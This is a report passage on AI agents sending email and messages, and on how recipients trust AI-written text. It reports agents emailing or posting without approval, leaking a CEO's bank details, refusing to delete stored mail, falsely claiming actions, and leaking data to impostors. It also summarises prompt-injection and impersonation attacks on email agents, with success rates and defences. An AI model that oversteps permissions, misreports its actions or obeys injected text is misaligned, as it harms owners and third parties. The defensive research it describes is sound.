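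Whether Stanton authorised the email depends on whether agreeing to Instinct's terms of service counts as authorisation. Screenshots of the terms, which testers shared on X, show that users allowed Instinct to enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind them. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company revised five days after the incident, describes an autonomous assistant that acts on the user's behalf and may engage third parties to complete a task. Stanton may have formally permitted far more than one harmless email, but she evidently expected the assistant to ask her first, as most people would.

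### Mail that Instinct kept

Another tester, Claire Vo, found that Instinct could still summarise her emails three hours after she cut off its access to her Google account. When she asked how, it answered that it had stored the emails as plain text for later searches.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* notes that the last stored email predated the disconnection. Instinct was apparently reading copies it had stored, and no one has confirmed that it could still access Vo's Gmail. Some summaries missed this distinction. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". It also refers to Stanton's one email as "emails".

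Withdrawing access disables the assistant's token, so it can no longer send from the owner's account. But it may still hold the contents of the mailbox and could repeat them through any other channel it has. A third tester, Peter Yang, asked Instinct to erase what it had kept from his Gmail account and reported that it refused. The company later added a setting for deleting such data.

### ChatGPT and the FBI

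On September 20, Katie Miller shared screenshots on X of a Reddit discussion in which a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covered the claim the same day. Miller's post had more than 8.2 million views within about two days.

Screenshots appear to show ChatGPT saying it had searched a connected Gmail account and sent a message, and promising to take no more unauthorised actions. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that an email was sent.

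Even if the screenshots are real, they are weak evidence. They show what the model wrote, but models sometimes write false accounts of what they or others have done, as in the AI Village emails. A model can write that it sent an email when the software never called the tool for sending. Its apology adds little, because models often write apologies when users accuse them, whether or not the accusation is true.

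The claim also has two parts, that ChatGPT sent the email and that nobody had asked it to. A copy in the Gmail account's Sent folder, with its technical headers, would be strong evidence for the first. Proving the second would require the whole conversation, including any earlier or standing instructions, because a user who had asked for help reporting a crime might have seemed to give permission. OpenAI's records could settle both points. Without such evidence, the story tells us hardly anything about what ChatGPT does, even though millions of people found it interesting.

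### A bank report in the wrong channel

In the best-documented case, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, wrote in October 2026 that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes his post, in which he added that the agent had done so "as me."

Mac was using Grok Bot, a product from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that lets one person run several agents, called Bots. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, sets out what went wrong:

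1. Mac created a personal "CFO" agent to report on his bank accounts every month. He gave it read-only access to them.
2. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat with his agents that he had named "My Personal Exec Team".
3. He had also connected his work Slack to one of his other agents.
4. On its first monthly run, the finance agent posted its report in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team".

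The report gave Mac's balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month, which according to Tangermann included the drains for a gym he was building in a barn. When Mac confronted the agent, it said the mistake was "on me" and offered to delete the post, but at least one colleague had already read it.

That colleague, the head of product, wrote to Mac that he must have meant to post the company's bank balance. He could see that something was wrong but assumed Mac had made a mistake, and apparently didn't consider that Mac hadn't posted the message. The West Point cadets likewise found an email odd but gave its sender the benefit of the doubt.

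Mac published screenshots of his exchange with the agent, and xAI's manual describes a set-up that could allow such a leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. According to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, all of a user's Bots share a computer, including its files and the websites it is signed in to. The logins for connected apps are stored elsewhere, but every Bot can use any app the user connects. The finance agent could therefore have reached Slack through either the shared browser or the connected app. In both cases, it could post there because Mac had given a different agent access to Slack.

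The manual also explains why the post appeared under Mac's name. The Slack app posts as the user who connected it, "not as a separate bot that has to be invited", so Mac's agent could post in any channel where Mac could. If the agent had needed an invitation, the post would probably have failed, because nobody would have invited a personal finance agent to a company channel. The head of product would have known at once what had happened if the agent had posted under its own name.

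Mac had taken some care. Read-only access meant that the agent couldn't move his money, but it did not limit where the agent could repeat what it had read. An agent that can read from one service and write to another can carry information between them, even if each permission looks safe on its own. The only thing keeping the report private was Mac's instruction, and the agent confused two places with similar names. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises users to back up safety limits with approvals and review rules "rather than memory alone". (Cursor, whose support system invented a login rule in 2025, runs part of the service.)

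Grok Bot already holds some messages for the user's approval. A user can give the Bots an email address of their own, and any email that a scheduled task produces from that address stays a draft until the user presses "Send". A similar rule for Slack would have let Mac check the channel name before the message revealed his savings to his colleagues.

### An answer on Meta's forum

In the Meta case of March 2026, according to the technology news site The Information, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to help analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's permission. The answer was wrong, and the employee who followed it accidentally exposed company and user data for about two hours to engineers who were not supposed to see it.

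Meta confirmed the incident, so the evidence for it is stronger than for Stanton's email or the supposed message to the FBI. The harm happened only because the agent both gave bad advice and published it before the engineer could judge it. If the agent had shown the advice only to her, she might have spotted the error, or at least decided whether to pass it on.

### Three ways to send the wrong thing

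Mac had asked for a report and got an accurate one. His agent's only mistake was sending it to the wrong place. A person can catch this kind of mistake quickly if the software prominently displays the recipient before sending a message. Keeping the agents' connections separate would have prevented it.

At Meta, the engineer wanted help with an answer, and the agent seems to have taken this as permission to publish one. People often leave this distinction unstated. "Can you deal with this?" may mean "write me a draft" from one manager and "send it" from another, and an employee learns which from experience. An agent needs either a setting that separates drafting from sending or a habit of asking before it sends.

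Stanton's email could have been either a misread permission or an unrequested action. If she had asked Instinct to arrange a dinner, for example, it might have treated writing to the guests as part of the job, which would be a misread permission. The email was an unrequested action if nothing she had asked for involved writing to anyone. Clearer instructions for a task can prevent misread permissions, but they can't prevent messages that are unrelated to any task.

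There is better evidence that assistants sometimes act without being asked, although it concerns reading, not sending. NewCore, a company that sells controls for AI agents, gave Grok Bot to some of its staff. Over five days in autumn 2026, two Bots made 31 requests to employees' email, calendars, Slack and other services while nobody was talking to them. One employee had turned down the offer of a morning check-in four times, and the requests came anyway. Heaton reports that none of the requests appeared in the Bot's chat history.

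NewCore benefits from making agents look risky, but xAI did not dispute the finding. It replied that background check-ins were a built-in feature, and on November 12 it added a setting for administrators to turn them off. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) describes the result in its headline as unapproved actions "by design". All 31 requests were attempts to read, and none succeeded, because NewCore had made every request wait for the employee's approval. But the same connections can also send email, as Heaton points out, so a company that allows background activity should know which actions it includes.

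### Personal assistants in work accounts

Mac's personal agent reached his company's executives because he had connected a work account to it. He was the chief executive, so the decision was arguably his to make, but other employees can often do the same without telling anyone. Microsoft 365 by default allows users to let an app into their own mailboxes, and Heaton warns that an employer who has never changed this setting may not know which assistants its staff have connected.

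Claude's business plans require the organisation's approval before an employee can link a mailbox, but an employee who connects a personal assistant to her work email may bypass that step. A client who gets an unrequested email from that mailbox will still treat it as the company's, and the company may not learn that it uses an AI agent for correspondence until the client replies.

Heaton recommends that employers review connected apps and require approval for new ones, but advises against a ban. Employees who can't connect an assistant to their work mailbox may forward their mail to a personal account that has one, where the employer can't see it. Some providers block connections until an administrator approves them. According to xAI, this often stops Grok Bot from connecting to company Google and Microsoft accounts.

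### What the stories leave uncounted

These cases don't show how often assistants send things they shouldn't, because nobody has published how many messages they sent correctly. Suppose 10,000 people test an assistant, each has it send 100 emails, and one email in 100,000 goes out unrequested. Ten people will have a story like Stanton's. If one of them has a large following, the public will hear about that failure but not about the 999,990 emails that were requested. The public would hear the same story if the failure rate were a hundred times higher.

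Good experiences are just as anecdotal. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct to manage email and track flights. He found it extremely useful, though its access to private data made him uneasy. A month without a disaster is compatible with both rates in the example. At a rate of one unrequested email in 1,000, someone whose assistant sends 100 emails a month has about a 90% chance of seeing none in that month.

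Harmless mistakes are probably the most undercounted. Stanton noticed hers, but an owner who rarely checks her Sent folder might never find out about a polite confirmation she didn't approve. The recipient wouldn't complain, since nothing about it seems wrong. Mac learned of his agent's mistake only because a colleague found the numbers strange. If the agent had posted a bland summary of the company's week, it might have continued doing so for months.

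### Why a harmless email can end trust

The OECD's monitor classes the Instinct reports as a "hazard" and not an "incident" because nobody has documented any harm. That is reasonable if harm means lost money or leaked data. But Stanton did lose the assurance that she had written or approved every email sent from her account, and after that evening she had to check.

The email's content makes little difference to this. Whatever allowed Instinct to send a harmless message without asking might also have allowed it to accept an offer or forward a confidential document. As far as she could tell, the message was harmless by luck, and she could not know what the next one would contain. As Stanton put it, "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero."

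One small mistake can be reason to withdraw all the trust an AI assistant has earned, though this may seem harsh given Stanton's own remark that every successful action earns a little more. If a new human assistant sent a harmless email too soon, most employers would talk to her and carry on, because they could expect the talk to work. They would know roughly why she made the mistake, and she would have a job to keep. An AI assistant may promise just as earnestly not to do it again, but the promise is worth little unless something in the software changes. Mac gave his agent a clear instruction before its first report, and it still posted to the wrong channel.

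Disconnecting the account is therefore sensible when an owner can't tell whether the fault has been fixed, but it also removes functions that hadn't failed. Stanton lost Instinct's help with her email, and Mac disconnected his calendars and payment services as well as his bank, although only the Slack post had gone wrong. If owners could let an assistant draft messages but not send them, they could remove only the ability that had failed.

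Recipients can't withdraw anything. Unless Stanton told the person who got the email in her name that she didn't send it, that person still has no reason to doubt that she did.

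## Company chatbots and email agents made to send an outsider's message

Outsiders can also deliberately make an agent send a message, whereas nobody intended Instinct to send Stanton's email or Mac's bank report to end up in the wrong channel. An agent that handles email reads text from strangers and is allowed to send from a trusted address, so a stranger's text may influence what the institution sends. One way this happens is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in an email, web page or document and wrongly treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. The outsider behind the FBI's false alert in 2021 needed a misconfigured server, but an outsider may need only a persuasive email to make an agent send a message.

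### Unwanted mail from companies' support addresses

Support systems were forwarding strangers' messages before they used any AI. In October 2025 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of emails within a few hours from the support systems of companies such as Discord, NordVPN, Tinder and The Washington Post. Some warned of a supposed police investigation into the site, and others were insults.

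The companies all used Zendesk, a customer service platform, and had set it to accept requests without checking that the email address given belonged to the person making the request. The automatic confirmation went to that address from the company's own domain, with a subject line written by the person making the request. Zendesk told KrebsOnSecurity that it recommends accepting requests only from verified users, but that some customers prefer to let anyone write in "due to various business reasons". One reason may be that people locked out of their accounts still need help.

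The abuse resumed in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users*, the messages got past most spam filters because they came from a legitimate system. Zendesk said it had added safety features, but another wave followed.

### Chatbots that trusted the wrong person

These confirmations could only repeat what somebody had typed into a form, but a chatbot can also write new text and sometimes look up bills or change account details. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, tested customer service chatbots over a few weekends and presented the results at the 2026 DEF CON security conference. The work earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026, *Hacking AI customer service agents*).

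Many chatbots offer to email customers a transcript of their conversation. De Ceukelaire found that outsiders could abuse this feature to send unwanted messages to third parties. In one case, a phishing email went out from a company's real support mailbox. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) points out that such an email would look as trustworthy as the company's other mail because it really did come from the company.

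Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would not consider abuse of a transcript feature urgent on its own. That may be because the harm falls on a stranger rather than on the company or its customer. Google's permission tiers also favor the account's owner.

More seriously, some chatbots did not properly check who was writing to them. They accepted a forged sender as the real customer, and could then disclose that customer's data or act on the account. In another example, an AI agent mistook an outsider's invented record of an approval for the company's own decision, which led to a $4,200 refund. The fake ServiceNow emails used much the same trick with an invented conversation.

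Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or describe their fixes. The bounties suggest that the companies took at least some of the reports seriously. But one report, about a way to get someone's login code through the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser, ended with the status "Won't Fix".

Prompt injection was only part of the problem. As Heaton notes, even a chatbot that never mistook a stranger's text for an instruction would be unsafe if it could send email or open accounts without checking who was asking. He advises companies to list everything their chatbot can do, not just what it can say, and to ask the supplier how the chatbot verifies the sender for each action.

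### Tests of 63 email applications

De Ceukelaire's findings come from a handful of unnamed systems. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a study they have since extended, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of systems to see whether an email from a stranger could take control of the agent that read it. They looked at 14 popular frameworks for building agents and found four that could handle email. They combined these four with six models from different companies and made 480 attempts, using only their own accounts and invented data.

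The attempts had four goals: to leak private mail, send a phishing email to one of the owner's contacts, give the owner false information, and clutter the mailbox or delete mail from it. Overall, 353 attempts (73.5%) succeeded. The phishing email went out in 81 of 120 attempts (67.5%). Across the four goals, attempts succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%).

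Simpler, well-known kinds of prompt injection succeeded in only 5% to 8% of attempts on the same agents. A company that tested only against those would have concluded that its agent was fairly safe. Ordinary filters would not have helped much either, since four popular spam and phishing detectors flagged between 5% and 9% of the researchers' emails.

Wu and colleagues also took over all 63 of the finished email applications they tested, with each of six models. They repeated each attack until it succeeded, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 73.5%. With Gmail accounts, the 378 combinations of application and model took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts worked. A failed attempt hardly matters to an attacker, who can send another email for free.

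These tests of finished applications measured only whether an agent would leak private mail, so they do not show how many would have sent a phishing email. The researchers found the applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software, so the results may not apply to assistants that large mail providers build.

Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 suppliers, and 22 acknowledged them, including the suppliers of all four frameworks. Sixteen of the flaws received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. None of these sixteen had been fixed when the study came out, so the researchers withheld the numbers to avoid pointing attackers to the flaws.

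### Agents that believed a name or a deadline

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner who had set it up, and most had an email account. Some agents released emails to people who said only that they were in a hurry.

One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher, who had said that time was running out. Another agent refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number. It later released the email containing the number, along with bank details, to somebody who mentioned a deadline. (The owner and the details were fictional.)

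An agent also obeyed a researcher who had adopted its owner's display name, deleting its stored memory when told to. It had detected the same impersonation on another occasion because it noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's. In a later test, someone posing as the owner got the agent to email an invented accusation against a named person to everyone on its mailing list. Members of the laboratory were asking about the message within minutes.

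Phishing emails use rank, familiar names and urgency to persuade people, and these cues appeared to work on the agents too. How much they contributed is unclear, for the same reason that the West Point test could not isolate the effect of the colonel's rank. Two of the agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from non-owners who gave no good reason for asking, so they might have sent some of the messages without any mention of a deadline. The evidence that the claimed identity mattered is a little stronger, because the agent had refused the impostor's earlier requests, though those were for different things.

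Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are. The agents also resisted some attempts, including when one refused to help forge an email.

Trusting a name is more excusable in people than in software, because people don't have time to verify every message. A program can check each one by comparing the account's ID with the owner's, which takes a fraction of a second. The program has to run this check outside the model, so that nothing in a message can prevent it.

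### Warnings and enforced limits

The cheapest defence is to tell the agent to distrust what strangers write. Wu and colleagues tried this and several alternatives against their own attack:

| Defence | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| General warnings, or marks separating the email from the instructions | 71.3–72.9% |
| A model that looks for attacks | 69.6–71.0% |
| A warning written for this particular attack | 60.6% |
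| A check that the agent's actions fit the user's task | 37.5% |
| Limits on which tools the agent can use for a task | 26.7% |
| A check of the email's claims against the mail provider's records, and of the action against the user's task | 0% |

The defences that worked best restricted what the agent could do, while the weaker ones relied on a model to recognise the deception. None of the 480 attempts succeeded against the last defence, which is impressive, but the researchers designed it for this attack. It would be less useful against a false claim that can't be checked against a mail provider's records, such as a supplier's supposed change of bank account.

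Companies can also impose simpler limits that do not depend on recognising an attack. Each of them removes something that makes an agent useful.

Dartmouth's *Email Tool* describes a feature of the college's AI chat service that can email only the person who is logged in. The model decides whether to send an email but cannot choose the recipient, and a footer identifies Dartmouth Chat as the sender. A stranger's text might still distort the email the user receives, but the tool could not send that email to anyone else.

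This restriction is fine for reminders and summaries, but it means the tool can't arrange a meeting or answer a client. A support desk could use a looser version, in which the agent replies only to the address already on the customer's account. The agent then couldn't help a customer who had lost access to that address, or copy in a customer's landlord at her request.

Zendesk's *How to effectively prevent and block spam tickets received from anonymous users* recommends removing the parts of the first automatic reply that repeat the requester's words, so that the systems of companies that use Zendesk don't pass on strangers' messages. The false requests still arrive, and a third party may still get unwanted confirmations, but these no longer contain the stranger's message. A small drawback is that a genuine customer with several open requests may not know which one a confirmation refers to.

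An electricity supplier could let its agent choose only among approved replies and fill in amounts and dates only from the billing records. This would prevent the agent from sending an outsider's text or inventing a refund period. But customers with a problem that no template covers would have to wait for a person, and answering such questions is a large part of why companies want a language model.

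*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) covers ten applications, including an email assistant and a customer service chatbot, and replaces simple designs that are open to prompt injection with safer ones. One general approach is to divide the work between a part that reads strangers' mail but cannot send anything and a part that can send but never receives the mail itself.

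At the supplier, for instance, one model could read a customer's email and output only a category, such as "refund date". Ordinary software would look up the date in the customer's account and pass it, with the category, to whatever writes the reply. A hidden instruction in the email could at worst produce the wrong category. The protection weakens if the first model passes on a summary instead, because the summary might contain the instruction.

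The separation also blocks some legitimate requests. An assistant that never lets an email choose its actions can't carry out an owner's instruction to "do what Sarah asks in her email".

A company can require people to prove that they control an email address before its system writes to that address. In March 2026, Zendesk introduced this check for anonymous requests through its customers' help centres, but let customers turn it off. In Zendesk's *Verification for anonymous help center requests* (2026), a product manager strongly recommends the check but adds that it is "not our preferred method for stopping spam". The company prefers rate limits and detection, which can stop abusers without adding a step for everyone else. But its rate limits had not prevented the flood of messages in October 2025.

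The March check does not cover requests that arrive by email. For those, Zendesk (2026) has made SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks on incoming mail compulsory. On June 18, accounts that already used the checks lost the option to turn them off, and on September 23 Zendesk began switching them on for the others. The minimum setting suspends only clear forgeries, because a stricter one could also suspend genuine forwarded mail.

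Verification limits who can pose as a customer, but a verified customer can still write a message that misleads the agent. Someone who has hijacked a customer's mailbox would also pass verification. De Ceukelaire found ways to impersonate someone else even when a company authenticated incoming mail.

Limits on subjects and recipients reduce the usefulness of a support desk's agent less than that of a personal AI assistant. Most customers ask about a few subjects and need a reply at one known address, so the desk can restrict its agent tightly and pass other cases to staff. A personal assistant is useful largely because it can write to anyone about anything, so its owner may prefer to approve each message before it goes out.

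## What recipients think of messages they believe an AI wrote

When an AI agent sends email from a familiar address, most recipients have no reason to wonder who wrote it. Occasionally they learn from a label. In February 2023, students at Vanderbilt University found a line crediting ChatGPT at the bottom of an email about a mass shooting.

### A condolence email

A few days after a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University, the diversity office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, sent an email signed by two deans and a graduate student. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), the email called the shootings a reminder that people should take care of each other and urged readers to help make the campus safe and inclusive. A note in small print, formatted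 like an academic citation, described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT.

A student whose sister attended Michigan State saw "a sick and twisted irony" in making a computer write about community, HuffPost reported. One of the deans apologised the next day for "poor judgment". The dean still endorsed the email's message, but acknowledged that using ChatGPT to speak for the college at a time of sorrow went against the college's values. The head of the college did not know about the email before it went out. The two deans who signed it stepped back from their work in the diversity office during an investigation.

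The email came from the office it named and credited its source, but the student complained that nobody had bothered to think about the message. Rob Pike similarly resented an accurate thank-you note from an AI agent.

Students might have disliked such an impersonal email even if a person had written it. It ran to 297 words, according to BuzzFeed News' *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email*, but did not mention any university service that students could contact for support, according to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of believing an AI wrote it, researchers show people the same text and vary only what they believe about its author.

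### The same text with a different supposed author

In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), a study done three years before ChatGPT came out, people read the profiles of Airbnb hosts and rated how far they would trust each host, from 0 to 100. Humans had written every profile.

In the first experiment, 389 people rated hosts' profiles. One group believed the hosts had written all the profiles, and the other believed an AI system had. The average rating was 66.64 in both groups.

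The result changed when the researchers told new participants that AI had written some profiles and hosts had written the rest. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. This doesn't show that the suspicion reduced trust, because someone who dislikes a host for another reason may also find the profile mechanical. A third experiment, with 208 people, randomly assigned what participants were told about who wrote the profiles. Earlier readers had thought some of these profiles sounded like AI and others sounded human. The AI-sounding profiles scored 1.8 points higher than the others when participants believed that hosts had written everything, but about 2.5 points lower when a label identified them as computer-generated.

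Jakesch and colleagues call this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Readers trusted hosts less for using AI only when they thought other hosts had not used it. An ordinary inbox now has a similar mix of messages written by people and by AI. But the effect in the third experiment was small, a difference of about four points out of 100.

Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, ran a similar test with emails. They divided 147 people into three groups and gave each the same 12 emails, again all written by people. One group read that the sender had written them, another that the sender had used a smart auto-complete system, and the third that an advanced AI system had written them on the sender's behalf. Participants then answered three questions about each email, which the researchers averaged into a trust score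 from 1 to 5:

| Type of email | Sender wrote it | Sender had AI help | AI wrote it | Drop from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to a company about a product | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Condolences on the death of a pet | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 0.41 |

Trust fell for every type of email. It fell most for the condolences, but it fell slightly more for the product question than for the party invitation, so the drop did not grow steadily as emails became more personal. The drops are also hard to compare because participants answered different questions about the emails. For the condolences, they judged whether the sender really cared, while for the product question they judged, among other things, whether the customer would buy.

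Liu and colleagues also interviewed ten students, who all thought it inappropriate to let AI write a highly personal email. One of them admitted, though, to forgetting while reading that AI was supposed to have written the messages.

### Praise from a manager

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman found a much larger penalty in the workplace. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes their survey of 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States. Each participant read one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The versions differed in whether the participant or a supervisor had supposedly sent the email, and in how much of it AI had written.

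The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of participants considered a supervisor sincere when AI had only lightly edited the supervisor's email, compared with between 40% and 52% when AI had written most of it. The share who found the email professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. When AI had done the most writing and participants could not see the supervisor's instructions to it, 25% agreed that the supervisor was the author, compared with 93% for light editing.

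Participants were more lenient when they imagined using AI themselves. Cardon thinks people assume they would read through their own email and make it sound like them, but that a manager wouldn't want to take the time.

These drops look much larger than those in the earlier experiments, partly because the measures differ. If many people move from just above the middle of a scale to just below it, the share who agree can halve while the average hardly changes. The researchers also pointed out which passages AI had written, which nobody does in a real inbox. Praise from a manager is also worth little unless the manager means it, while a meeting reminder is useful either way.

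### What disclosure costs the sender

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested how disclosing AI use affects trust across many kinds of work in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell each time someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

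Trust still fell when the researchers softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the result. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, by the same researchers, adds that the effect extended to routine emails and to organisations such as investment funds. The effect was weaker among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among people who used AI often. It appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to label AI messages would probably not remove it.

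*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) proposes an explanation for why disclosing AI use lowers trust. On this account, people first notice that using AI for the task is unusual. They then wonder whether the person who used it is committed to the work and whether the result reflects that person's own judgment, and these doubts lower trust. The results of a new experiment and a replication both fitted this explanation.

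But in another part of the study, 130 people imagined an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 (42%) had no concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. The researchers analysed only the other 76, because they wanted to know what the concerns were, not how many people had them.

If the trust penalty arises because using AI seems unusual, it should shrink as AI becomes common. The first Airbnb experiment fits this, since participants did not trust a host less for using AI when every host seemed to use it. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves, and they consider it unclear whether the penalty will fade.

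### Trust in the sender and trust in the message

A recipient can think less of a sender and still believe the message. Participants in Cardon and Coman's survey rated the heavily AI-written emails as no less effective, and sometimes as slightly more effective. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a similar finding by the researcher Irene Rae that an AI label did not change readers' trust in a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports that political messages were just as persuasive with the label, even though 92% of participants believed it.

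Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, offer an explanation for the damage to the sender's reputation. Across two studies, 399 people imagined getting a message from somebody they knew. Some saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of it.

An apology normally suggests that the sender is warm, and a message blaming the recipient normally suggests that the sender is cold. The AI label weakened both impressions. When participants rated the sender's warmth directly, the label lowered the ratings for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. They apparently treated the labelled message as weaker evidence about the sender rather than as a sign of bad character.

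This suggests that labeling some institutional emails as AI-written would do little harm. A notice that a refund is coming reveals almost nothing about anyone's character. A label is more likely to harm an apology for a late refund, because the apology is supposed to show that somebody at the company is sorry. However, Khadpe and colleagues tested messages between acquaintances, so applying their findings to companies is an inference.

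An AI label can also change whether readers believe a message. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, an experiment with 433 people, an AI label made correct science texts less credible and false ones more credible. If customers reacted the same way to a support desk's email, a label would make them less likely to believe a correct refund date and more likely to believe a wrong one. This is only one experiment on one kind of text, but it is a reason not to assume that labels help readers tell true messages from false ones.

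### What happens without a label

All these penalties depend on the recipient knowing or suspecting that AI was involved. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, published by Katie Couric Media, Zhu and Molnar describe dividing more than 1,300 people in the United States into four groups, which read the same messages with different information about the source. People who knew that AI had written a message described its sender as lazy and insincere, while those who believed that a person had written the same text chose words such as "genuine" and "thoughtful". But as the article's title indicates, most people don't realise that AI wrote a message unless somebody tells them.

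In November 2026, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two AI models rewrite them in various ways. Then 214 regular LinkedIn users each rated four posts, one original and three rewritten, without knowing that AI had altered any of them. The rewriting had no detectable effect on trust. The researchers then asked participants whether a person alone had written each post. Participants were right 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume that one had.

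One instruction to the models was to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers trusted the resulting posts more, although the author had neither supplied nor checked the added idea. The agents in AI Village similarly made their emails more appealing by inventing testimonials and player numbers. A reader who sees only the finished text may take an extra detail as a sign that the author knows the subject.

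### Whether to disclose anyway

Apart from honesty, the best reason for an institution to disclose its use of AI is that being found out may damage trust more than disclosure does. Schilke and Reimann tested this directly and found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the person disclosed it.

That favors disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, concealment still loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above one half. A person who sends one AI-written email to one reader may well avoid exposure, because readers are bad at detecting AI, but a company that sends thousands probably won't. Cursor's customers discussed "Sam" on public forums, and what they learned about one reply applied to every other reply signed with that name. The argument for disclosure is therefore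 stronger for institutions than for individuals.

In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon argues that disclosing AI use may do little harm to trust in routine notices, whatever its effect in personal messages. He cites his other research, in which workers tolerated routine AI messages but were harsher about sympathy emails and performance reviews. Advertising is a loose parallel. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosing AI use lowered the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines.

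There is less direct evidence on email. Liu and colleagues compared routine and personal emails and found the largest drop in trust for condolences, but their routine email was a customer's question to a company, so nobody had to rely on information from an institution. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even for routine emails. Cardon and Coman's survey used only a message of congratulation. None of these studies gave people a notice about their own refund or appointment from an organisation they dealt with.

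Many institutional emails are partly personal. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) discusses teachers who use AI to write to parents. These teachers speak for the school and are accountable for what the message says about a pupil, but the parent also wants to know what the teacher thinks of the child. Vanderbilt's email was official too, and the student who objected to it had wanted somebody to reflect before writing it.

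### When a recipient should start checking

A simple model shows when sender trust stops being sensible. Let *p* be the chance that a message is sound, *B* the gain from acting on a sound message at once instead of checking it, and *L* the loss from acting on an unsound one. Acting at once pays when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes three minutes and a mistake takes two and a half hours to fix. In units of three minutes, *B* is 1 and *L* is 50, so the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

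Suppose a recipient gains 1 unit by acting on a sound message and loses 50 by acting on an unsound one. If 1% of messages are unsound, acting on 100 of them without checking leaves her 49 units ahead. If 3% are unsound, it leaves her 53 units behind. Two more unsound messages per hundred are therefore enough to make checking all of them worthwhile.

The threshold depends heavily on what a mistake would cost:

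| Cost of a mistake, if a check takes three minutes | Highest share of unsound messages at which acting at once pays |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.7% |
| 2.5 hours | 2.0% |
| 50 hours | 0.1% |

A sensible recipient would lose trust in some kinds of message from an address before others. She might start phoning to confirm changes of bank details while still believing every reminder about a meter reading.

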